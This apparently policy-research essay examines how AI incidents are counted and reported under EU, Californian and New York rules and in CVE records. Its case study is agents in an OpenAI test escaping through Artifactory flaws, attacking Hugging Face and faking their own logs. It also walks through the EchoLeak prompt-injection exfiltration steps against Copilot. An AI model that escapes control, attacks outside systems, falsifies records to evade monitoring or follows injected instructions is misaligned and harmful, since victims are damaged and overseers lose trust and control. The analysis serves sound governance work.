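Each of these totals is right for a different job. An engineer at JFrog needs the eight records, because each describes a flaw to repair and lets customers check whether they have the fix. If there were only a single record, "agents escaped through Artifactory", JFrog could close the case after fixing one flaw. But the number of records is a poor measure of damage. The eight flaws contributed to at most one known break-in, and a flaw that nobody ever exploits adds as much to the total as one that lets an intruder into a company.

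The database's single entry better serves people who want to learn from harm, because it keeps the model, the repository and the victim together, so a reader can see how they interacted. But a count of entries doesn't show how large each event was. Another entry in the AI Incident Database covers 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts, and a third covers an Anthropic model that reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety unless the researcher also knows how much people used each system and how uneven the news coverage was.

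Units of compensation, such as the insurance occurrence, help decide who gets paid and how much, but they are the least useful units for prevention. Where an occurrence begins and ends depends on a contract that the engineers may never have read, and both the insurer and the insured have money at stake in the answer. If OpenAI and its insurer agreed that there had been two occurrences, that would not help explain why the agents got out.

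So it seems best to keep the counts separate and link them. An entry for the July events could list the eight CVE identifiers, the June takeover as a related incident, and each organisation that suffered a loss. Both systems already allow this, since CNAs can explain in a record how several identifiers relate, and the database's editors can link related incidents. The links would also make it harder for a company to report fewer incidents by choosing the largest unit.

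This would not settle where to draw the lines. Sidhu and colleagues list several counting questions as open problems: when a single AI incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count the harm when one model affects many people, or does so through many separate deployments. On severity, they ask where a near miss ends and an actual incident begins.

The question about deployments may be the most pressing, since thousands of companies can build products on the same model. One possible approach is to adapt the CVE rule for shared specifications, which was written for a different purpose. If deployers could have used the model safely, for example by narrowing its permissions, each unsafe deployment is a separate failure with its own repair. If no deployer could have used it safely, there is one failure, and the developer has to fix it. Safety is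 much harder to establish for a model than for a protocol, however, because a model's behaviour varies with the prompt and software around it.

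## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Most AI incidents create no legal duty to report them. A reporting law has to define the few that do, and companies have to apply that definition within days, usually before they understand the cause. Most legislators have defined reportable incidents by how severe the harm was, while some newer rules look at what the model did, whether or not anyone was harmed. The choice affects who investigates, how soon they start and what evidence they find, and so how well they can establish the cause.

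### Harm as the trigger in Europe

The OECD's definition of an AI incident creates no duties, but the European Union's law uses similar wording. Under both, an event counts if an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, so it still counts when a person or another program acted between the system's output and the damage. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework also allows for several causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the person reporting says whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. That person can also choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, the model and the system. A leaked credential would presumably go under "system", along with every other fault in the tools and infrastructure.

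The EU's AI Act uses a narrower definition than the OECD. A "serious incident" must lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A power cut that engineers reverse in an afternoon meets the OECD's definition but arguably not the EU's.

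Article 73 of the Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and in medical devices. A provider is the company that puts the system on the market. It must report within these limits, counted from when it (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in most cases;
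- 10 days if someone has died;
- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states at once.

In most cases the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later, so it can report that the system probably played a part before it knows why the system failed. But the provider itself judges whether the system played a part. It has 15 days to report from when it becomes aware of a serious incident, and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that blames the harm entirely on its customer's staff can therefore conclude that the 15-day period never began.

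The European Commission's draft guidance uses a "but for" test for direct causation, according to DLA Piper (2025), which checks whether the harm would have happened anyway. The law firm Freshfields notes that causation can also be indirect. On that reading, if a program misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result to choose the wrong treatment, the doctor's decision does not end the provider's duty to report. The draft defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance levels in the provider's technical documentation, but it warns against separating malfunctions strictly from other incidents. Otherwise a provider could promise little in its documentation and then deny that anything had malfunctioned. The Commission took comments until 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

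Article 73 also protects evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigators may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. How much infrastructure this rule covers depends on what counts as the AI system. For instance, when OpenAI replaced its compromised Artifactory repository in July 2026, it changed a shared service that many people would not consider part of any AI system.

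Which authority receives the report depends on who built the model. Under the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, a company that developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system that runs on it reports to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, with exceptions such as systems in regulated products. A company that built its system on somebody else's model reports to a national authority. If that authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it. National investigators may therefore see the system's tools and permissions well before they see anything about the model, and they could be tempted to blame the tools and permissions because they already have evidence about them.

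Few companies have to follow Article 73 yet. The amendments, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to A&O Shearman (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Under a separate duty that has applied since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, as Fischer and Presta explain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues observe that the Commission wants little causal detail at first. Its form includes questions such as "What is the likely cause?" and leaves the definitive root cause to the final report. They warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless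 a formal investigation follows.

### Injury and deception in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

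- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

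Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. This weakened the duty to report hacking, which now applies only when physical harm occurs, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. An earlier version relied on critical harm, defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The San Francisco Public Press reported that that version would have covered events with only a potential for serious harm. The amended Act uses California's definition but gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois has passed SB 315, which has the same deadline and start date and essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

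### The July break-in under these rules

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency office said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Three of SB 53's four incident categories are easy to rule out because nobody was physically hurt and nothing suggests harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

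It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. They did this during an evaluation, but the exemption may not apply, because it covers only evaluations meant to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking skill. Even without the exemption, the clause would require showing that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

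OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report at all. The break-in caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and may not have seriously harmed property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding.

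| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Status | July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Actual harm | None | No legal duty | Covered, if Hugging Face's losses count as harm to property |
| EU, high-risk systems | Four serious harms | 15, 10 or 2 days | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Not covered; OpenAI never put the research model on the market |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 | OpenAI notified; its duty to do so is unclear |
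| California SB 53 | Three kinds of harm, one of deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force | Officials said no |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 | Probably the same answer |
| US practices for control incidents | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent | None | Voluntary, since October 2026 | Covered |

The threshold influenced what the public knows about the cause. California did not require a report, so most of the published evidence came from OpenAI and from METR, which had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Outsiders therefore know a great deal about the agents' reasoning but less about the decisions of the people running the test. The state can also find out more without SB 53, and its attorney general has announced an investigation. But such an investigation starts after a company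 or a journalist has made the event public.

### Behaviour as the trigger

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA classify an event as a control incident based on an agent's significant uninstructed actions, whether or not they cause harm. A control incident can happen in development, evaluation or use. The practices define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

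A trigger of this kind can require a report early. It would have covered the takeover of Artifactory on 26 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's servers. It also draws attention to the model and the controls around it even when luck prevents any damage, whereas a trigger based on harm treats two identical failures differently if only one happens to hurt somebody.

Behaviour is harder to establish than harm. A hospital can see that a patient has died without knowing anything about the software. To show that an agent acted without instruction, an investigator has to rule out both an attacker's hidden prompt and a backdoor (behaviour that someone deliberately planted in the model). This takes detailed logs, and the investigator must establish what caused the action before anyone can classify the event. Some cases are hard to classify even with perfect logs. In July, many of OpenAI's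 agents acted on messages from other agents. The definition excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source", and it is unclear whether another agent counts as one. Treating the group of agents as the actor would avoid the difficulty, but this is not explicit in the practices.

NIST, NSA and CISA also give no measure of "significant" and leave a common system of severity scores to future work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) criticises California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for using "loss of control" without a definition that people can act on, which risks false alarms.

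Whether an incident must be reported can depend heavily on the type of trigger. During a test, Anthropic's model filed visa applications. Anthropic reported them to the government, although they injured nobody and so fall outside SB 53 and almost certainly outside the EU's definition of a serious incident. They would probably count as a control incident, however.

Hoefer recounts another episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew, so no reporting deadline would have fixed it. Deadlines that start at detection give a company no reason to look harder for incidents, so they need to be combined with a duty to monitor.

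Hoefer reports that in the same month the White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose their models' incidents immediately and repair any damage quickly. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials. The joint practices, which are voluntary, appeared the next day. They call for companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Fischer and Presta find no federal statute that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

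### Proposals to widen the duty

The think tank GovAI published a set of proposals in September 2026. It observed that the public had learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations:

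1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

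The second recommendation would have made the biggest difference in July, because the agents were in an internal test. The recommendations on data and agent identity deal more directly with causation. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and an investigator who doesn't know who the developer is cannot get the model's logs.

A wider duty to report has some political support. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the earlier one, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the July incident.

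In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that GovAI's focus on frontier developers is too narrow. RAISE selects the models it covers partly by the computing power used in training, but an agent built on a small model can do damage if its owner gives it enough access. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. Matias and Zhang would look instead at how autonomous a system is, where people use it and which tools it has. They would also extend reporting along the whole supply chain, because the developer of a model that anyone can download usually cannot see what happens to it afterwards.

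If only the model's developer has to report agent incidents, the authorities will hear mostly about models and little about the permissions and servers that deployers control. But if several companies share the duty, each may assume that another will report. A NIST bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

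### The price of more reports

A low threshold could produce a large number of reports. If a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and one in 10,000 involves a minor breach of the operator's limits, a duty to report every breach would produce 100 reports a day from that company alone. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider scope burdens both companies and authorities, particularly if officials have to read each report. They also describe the case for accepting this burden, which is that harms that look trivial one at a time may be severe in total, and that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses.

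Cybersecurity agencies already face this problem. A representative of a banking group told a US hearing that CISA is "deluged with information that's not helpful to them", according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*. Her complaint is plausible, though she had an interest in making it because her members would have had to file many of the reports. In November 2026 CISA revised its incident form to remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first, as Pogorelec describes in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026).

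Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. For AI incidents, that suggests a different threshold for each purpose. An authority trying to warn the next victim needs a short notice quickly, even if the cause is still unknown. Learning why a system failed requires preserved logs and perhaps months of work, which would be wasted on most near misses. A law could therefore require brief notice of any significant control incident, let companies report minor near misses in batches, and reserve full investigations for the most serious or puzzling cases. After one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government while it completed an internal investigation. It has admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

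The deadline would matter as much as the threshold. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about the Artifactory takeover on 27 June. If the law had covered control incidents and the clock had started with that alert, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, a day after the attack on Hugging Face's servers began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June. Even an early report would have helped only if an official had understood why a compromised package repository was important, and the people leading OpenAI's own response had not understood this.

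## Assigning a software flaw to a product and its maker

Under a reporting law, reports of harm go to an authority, whereas a vulnerability report goes to someone who can fix the product. On 27 July 2026, three weeks after OpenAI reported the flaw behind the June takeover, JFrog published its 13 CVE records for Artifactory, each listing the fixed version. OpenAI also helped JFrog reproduce the flaws and test the patches.

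### From the finder to the fix

The finder usually starts by writing privately to the maker. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, whether by reviewing the code or by using the product. If the maker is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), as JFrog is, it normally has the first right to assign an identifier. Otherwise the finder can go to another CNA whose scope covers the product, such as a national coordination centre. The CVE programme also has CNAs of last resort for products that no other CNA covers.

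A missing CVE record doesn't prove that there was no flaw. A CNA can reserve a number before it tells the public anything. OpenAI, which assigns numbers for its own products, often does this once it has confirmed a flaw and started work on a fix. The record may also appear after the fix. When JFrog released a version of Artifactory on 26 October that fixed several serious flaws, it withheld their CVE numbers to protect customers who had not upgraded, according to its *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*.

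The CNA then names the supplier, the product and the versions. Vulnerability databases translate this into a standard string. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the string for one of the July flaws, which begins with codes for "application", "jfrog" and "artifactory". A customer's scanning software can compare the string with a list of what the customer has installed. This works only for things that people install or use under a name and a version number, so a company can't scan its servers for "reward hacking".

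Naming the product also identifies who can issue a fix, but someone else may have to install it. JFrog patched its own cloud service, while customers who run Artifactory on their own machines had to upgrade it themselves, and many were slow to do so. In September, Smith (2026) reported in *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* that attackers were exploiting three Artifactory flaws weeks after the patches came out.

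None of these fields records fault. A subtle error that survived years of expert review gets the same kind of record as a careless one. The CNA doesn't have to say whether customers had ignored the maker's advice or who has exploited the flaw. That probably makes the scheme work better, since a company can publish a record about its own product without admitting negligence. A lawyer who cites the record as proof of negligence is using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

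### Choosing the kind of mistake

The CNA can also pick an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The catalogue is a hierarchy, with broad classes such as "improper authentication" at the top and more specific mistakes below. MITRE advises choosing the most specific entry that describes the root cause.

JFrog followed this advice for CVE-2026-65616, a flaw that let ordinary users obtain an administrator's token. Artifactory had failed to check a token's digital signature properly, so JFrog chose CWE-347, "Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature". An engineer who reads this knows which check is missing. For two other July flaws, JFrog chose CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information. MITRE discourages the use of CWE-200 because it describes a consequence that dozens of different mistakes could have.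 MITRE also discourages the broad entries that JFrog chose for two more flaws, so 4 of the 13 records give outsiders little idea of the mistake. JFrog's own engineers presumably know what they fixed, but these records make it harder for other people to study which mistakes recur.

### Scoring the severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The maker, a government agency or a database can each produce a score. The US National Vulnerability Database's staff work from public information, according to its *CVE-2026-66014 Detail*.

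Version 3.1 uses a formula. NCSC-NL, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, published the values for the July records, and the calculation for the token flaw is as follows.

- **Exploitability.** The attacker can work over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and does not depend on anything another user does (0.85). The formula multiplies these by a constant: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84.
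- **Impact.** The flaw could cause a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each worth 0.56. The formula combines them so that each additional loss adds less than the one before: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87.

The sum is 8.71, which the rules round up to 8.8, or "high".

Four of the July records describe server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. NCSC-NL scores these between 6.5 and 6.8, or "medium". Yet OpenAI's agents used this kind of flaw to reach the internet, and from there they attacked Hugging Face. The scores are lower partly because NCSC-NL set "scope" to "unchanged", which limits the assessment to harm within Artifactory's own security boundary. That is defensible for a typical customer, but it means a flaw can be a decisive step in an attack on another company and still receive a medium score.

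### Harm beyond the vulnerable system

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains CVSS, tried to improve on this in version 4, published in November 2023. Version 4 replaces "scope" with two sets of impact values. One set describes harm to the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw. The other describes harm to subsequent systems, meaning any others harmed as a result.

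In a hypothetical case, a company's AI assistant reads staff email and can search a separate document store. An attacker sends an employee an email with a hidden instruction. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant looks up confidential documents and sends them to the attacker. The attacker works over a network, needs no account and faces no special obstacle. The employee's request counts as passive interaction because the employee did nothing unusual. The attacker also controls a little of the assistant's output, which is a low loss of integrity.

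The loss of confidentiality is high, but the scorer has to decide which system it occurred in. If the document store is a separate system, the assistant has no loss of confidentiality, and the scorer assigns the high loss to a subsequent system.

Version 4 has no simple formula for turning these values into a number. FIRST sorted all the possible combinations into 270 groups, had experts compare them, and gave each group a score that applies to its worst member. The group for this flaw starts at 6.5. The worst member would also do high damage to the integrity and availability of subsequent systems, and this flaw does neither, so the calculator makes a deduction:

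1. The next group down on subsequent harm starts at 5.3, a gap of 1.2.
2. The flaw is four steps out of five away from the worst member, so the calculator takes 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96.
3. It averages this with the deductions for three other characteristics, which are all zero here: 0.96 ÷ 4 = 0.24.
4. The score is 6.5 − 0.24 = 6.26, which rounds to 6.3.

The result changes if the scorer treats the document store as part of the assistant.

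| Where the high loss of confidentiality falls | Score |
|---|---|
| Only in subsequent systems, because the document store is separate | 6.3 (medium) |
| Only in the vulnerable system, because the store is part of the assistant | 7.1 (high) |
| In both, because the assistant's own stored conversations leak too | 8.3 (high) |

The first two rows describe the same leak. An AI assistant has few natural boundaries because it is valuable for its connections to other systems, so a maker that prefers a lower score could often argue for defining the assistant narrowly. Version 4 still lets a reader see from the values where the scorer put the harm, but its adoption is patchy. For example, INCIBE gave CVE-2026-66014 a version 3 score of 8.8 while listing its version 4 score as awaiting analysis.

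### Prompts and outputs as weaknesses

MITRE added two CWE entries in 2024 for products that contain a language model. CWE-1426 covers a product that fails to check a generative model's output adequately before using it, such as a program that runs whatever database command the model writes. CWE-1427 covers a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from someone else's text.

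Both entries place the mistake in the product around the model. They treat the model as a component whose behaviour nobody can fully control, so the duty to check falls on the developer who connected it to other software. This suits a scheme for finding someone to issue a repair, because that developer can add a check within a week, while retraining a model may take months and may not work.

Neither entry is a simple label for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. MITRE notes that prompt injection is an attack, which can succeed because of several weaknesses. If an assistant reads a hostile web page, the mistake might be in how the developer built the prompt, in the decision to trust the page, or in the permissions that let the assistant act on what it read, so two careful classifiers could easily choose different entries.

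### EchoLeak

In June 2025 Microsoft published a record, CVE-2025-32711, for a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, called it EchoLeak and explained the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025):

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. They read as if they were meant for the employee, which gets them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts.
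2. The employee later asks Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image. The attacker has specified a link format that Copilot's link filter misses.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. The address belongs to a Microsoft service that the browser is allowed to contact, and this service forwards the request, with the confidential details, to the attacker.

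The employee never has to click on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3, repaired it on its own servers and told customers they did not need to act.

The model, tooling and infrastructure layers all contributed to EchoLeak, but the record lists only one product and one maker. This was practical because Microsoft controlled both filters, the browser policy and the forwarding service, and fixing any one of them could have stopped the attack. Copilot ran on OpenAI models, which the record does not mention. The repair closed one route out of Copilot, but the underlying model could still treat text in an email as an instruction. Another company that connected the same model to its own email would have had to find and close its own routes.

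### Flaws that no patch removes

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form meant only for data. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and has no reliable internal boundary between them. The agency therefore advises developers to limit what an attacker can do after a successful injection.

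Some people conclude that such a flaw is not a vulnerability in the usual sense. When OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' output, on the grounds that these are not discrete bugs that someone can fix directly. This view has some merit, because a record normally helps a customer by leading to a patched version. A record of the flaw "language models follow instructions" would apply to almost every AI product and stay open indefinitely.

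The CVE programme can list a flaw that has no patch. Its rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it has a tag for flaws in products the maker no longer supports. A customer who learns of an unfixable flaw can still disconnect the product or take away its permissions.

Whether a flaw has a security effect seems a better test for giving it a record than whether a patch exists. EchoLeak exposed confidential data, so it qualifies easily. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, often doesn't. If a jailbroken chatbot gives someone instructions for making a poison, the harm could be far worse than a data leak, but no computer system has lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The case for a record is much stronger if the same jailbreak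 makes an agent delete a customer's files, because that is a security effect.

Jailbreaks are also hard to assign to a single product. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. The companies had trained separate models by similar methods, and the models had similar weaknesses even though the companies had not copied a faulty library from one another.

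Under the CVE programme's current position, an AI flaw can have a record if it meets the same conditions as any other flaw, and the CNA for the product, often its maker, makes the first decision. OpenAI's policy excludes misconfigurations, informational findings and "defense-in-depth" fixes, which add protection without closing a specific hole. These exclusions are common in software security, but they leave out a lot for an AI product because so much of its safety depends on configuration and layers of partial protection.

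### Separate reports for AI flaws

Several researchers would rather create a separate channel for reporting AI flaws than extend the existing one for software. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) observe that people who find a harmful behaviour in a model have no settled way to report it. They propose that developers publish extended model cards, which set out what a model is for and how it should behave. A flaw would be a departure from the card, and an independent panel would rule on disputes between the finder and the developer. When no patch is available, the developer could respond to a valid report by correcting the card.

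*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, in which 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's safety programme paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. The exercise showed that outsiders can produce reports a developer can act on, but it was a weaker test of impartiality because the panel represented the developer.

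Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) extend the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They make three proposals:

- Finders should use a standard report that identifies the system and its version, explains how to reproduce the flaw and states which policy it violates.
- Developers should accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
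- A coordination centre should pass each report to every developer whose system may have the same flaw.

The third proposal deals with jailbreaks that work on many models. The CVE scheme assumes that a flaw belongs to one maker unless makers share code or a specification, and the proposal also drops this assumption.

One objection is that AI flaws can be hard to reproduce. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 attempts, a developer who tries the reported prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905) and may close the report in good faith. Finders would have to report how often the misbehaviour occurred and in how many attempts, which takes more work than sending a screenshot. Another objection is that developers could receive too many reports. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after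 a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. A programme for AI flaws could attract even more, because "undesirable behaviour" covers much more than "security flaw".

Publication is also riskier when there is no patch, because a public report of a jailbreak that still works shows attackers what to type. A developer that writes its own model card can promise very little in it and so have few flaws. The European Commission's draft guidance tries to close the same loophole for malfunctions. Cattell and colleagues' independent panel would help only if it could also find fault with the card.

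The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which is separate from CVE, accepts flaws in security, ethics and performance. One entry covers a model whose rating of the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in" changed with the name of the country that followed. CVE does not cover such flaws. But Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's site. AVID has since added ordinary software flaws. A 2026 entry lists a 2022 authentication flaw in Artifactory because AI developers often use Artifactory. By that standard, flaws in most data-centre software would count as AI vulnerabilities, and a reader looking for flaws in models would have to search through them all.

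None of these objections seems fatal, but they suggest that a flaw report should name a system and its configuration as precisely as a CVE record names a product. A report that only calls the model "deceptive" doesn't give anyone a specific problem to fix.

### The records for July 2026

Thirteen records of software flaws came out together after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Dutch agency NCSC-NL listed all 13 in an advisory and wrote that an OpenAI model had exploited them, citing OpenAI's public statement. This goes further than its source. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described one unknown flaw that gave the models internet access, and said it had reported others that its models identified during the subsequent review.

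The credits don't show which flaws the agents exploited either. According to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, at least three of the records name OpenAI researchers as the reporters, but neither company had confirmed that the agents exploited these flaws. OpenAI also reported some flaws that its models found only afterwards, so a credit to OpenAI doesn't establish that a flaw was exploited.

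OpenAI's technical report of 26 August allows a better match. It gives CVE numbers for only two flaws but describes others in enough detail to compare them with JFrog's list.

| Record | Flaw | Use by the agents | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65616 | Artifactory accepted a forged token | Takeover of the repository on 26 June | Close match, unconfirmed |
| CVE-2026-65617 | Unsafe handling of package data | Second takeover, on 13 July | Close match, unconfirmed |
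| CVE-2026-65618, -65923, -65924 and -65925 | Artifactory could be made to fetch outside addresses | Possibly the route to the internet | Right kind of flaw; nobody has said which, if any |
| CVE-2026-42018 | A visitor without an account could get a token | Agents obtained anonymous tokens on 9 July | Possible match |
| CVE-2026-66384 | Files could be written outside the intended cache | Agents replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's cache | Named by OpenAI, which says it did not contribute to the break-in |
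| CVE-2026-53362 | Flaw in the Linux kernel, already public | Agents took over an OpenAI machine on 19 July | Named by OpenAI; after the break-in |
| CVE-2026-82329 | An outsider could become administrator | None known | No evidence of a link |

Neither OpenAI nor JFrog has publicly linked a CVE number to the flaw that let the agents back onto the internet in early July, although the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without it. The two flaws for which OpenAI does give numbers played no part in the break-in. Anyone who wants to learn from the incident has to match descriptions of the flaws to CVE records by hand, because a CVE record has no required field for incidents in which someone used the flaw.

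CVE-2026-82329 is the record most likely to cause confusion, because it affects the same product, JFrog rated it critical, and attackers used it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) notes reports of exploitation and that the US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. But JFrog's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), the CVE record, dates from 28 August, two days after OpenAI's technical report, so the flaw's absence from that report proves nothing. JFrog's advisory does not connect the flaw with OpenAI's test, and the takeovers that OpenAI describes have other explanations. The flaw should stay off the list of flaws linked to the test unless someone produces evidence of a connection.

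### The failures without a record

The models' conduct received no CVE record. The research model did not require one because it was never public. OpenAI withdrew that model. By 23 July, the company had shut down most of the work that used this family of models and locked away their weights, and on 25 July it stopped training the research model. This was probably more effective than most patches, but it left no fixed version for anyone else to check.

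GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case, because it took part in the attack and OpenAI sells it. Suppose a researcher reported that Sol sometimes attacks other companies' servers when it can't complete a task. OpenAI, as the CNA for its own products, would decide whether this was a vulnerability. It could reply that the agents had run without the commercial product's safeguards. That answer would be reasonable, but OpenAI would have an interest in the outcome.

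Some failures in the infrastructure layer went unrecorded too. OpenAI's own policy would class the shared Artifactory credential, which made the first message board possible, as a misconfiguration at most. From 26 June to 4 July the agents controlled Artifactory by installing plugins, small scripts that add functions to it. On 5 September JFrog turned off remote plugin installation by default, a change that has no CVE number in its release notes. JFrog described the change as security hardening and did not mention the incident, so the connection is a guess, but a customer who followed only the CVE records would have missed a change that removes one of the agents' methods.

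A flaw report of the kind Longpre and colleagues propose could have covered the message board in May, when nobody outside OpenAI had suffered harm. It could have described the behaviour, the model and the shared credential together. The report would have had to reach the people who led the response in July, who did not know the message board existed.

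## Labelling causes in AI incident databases

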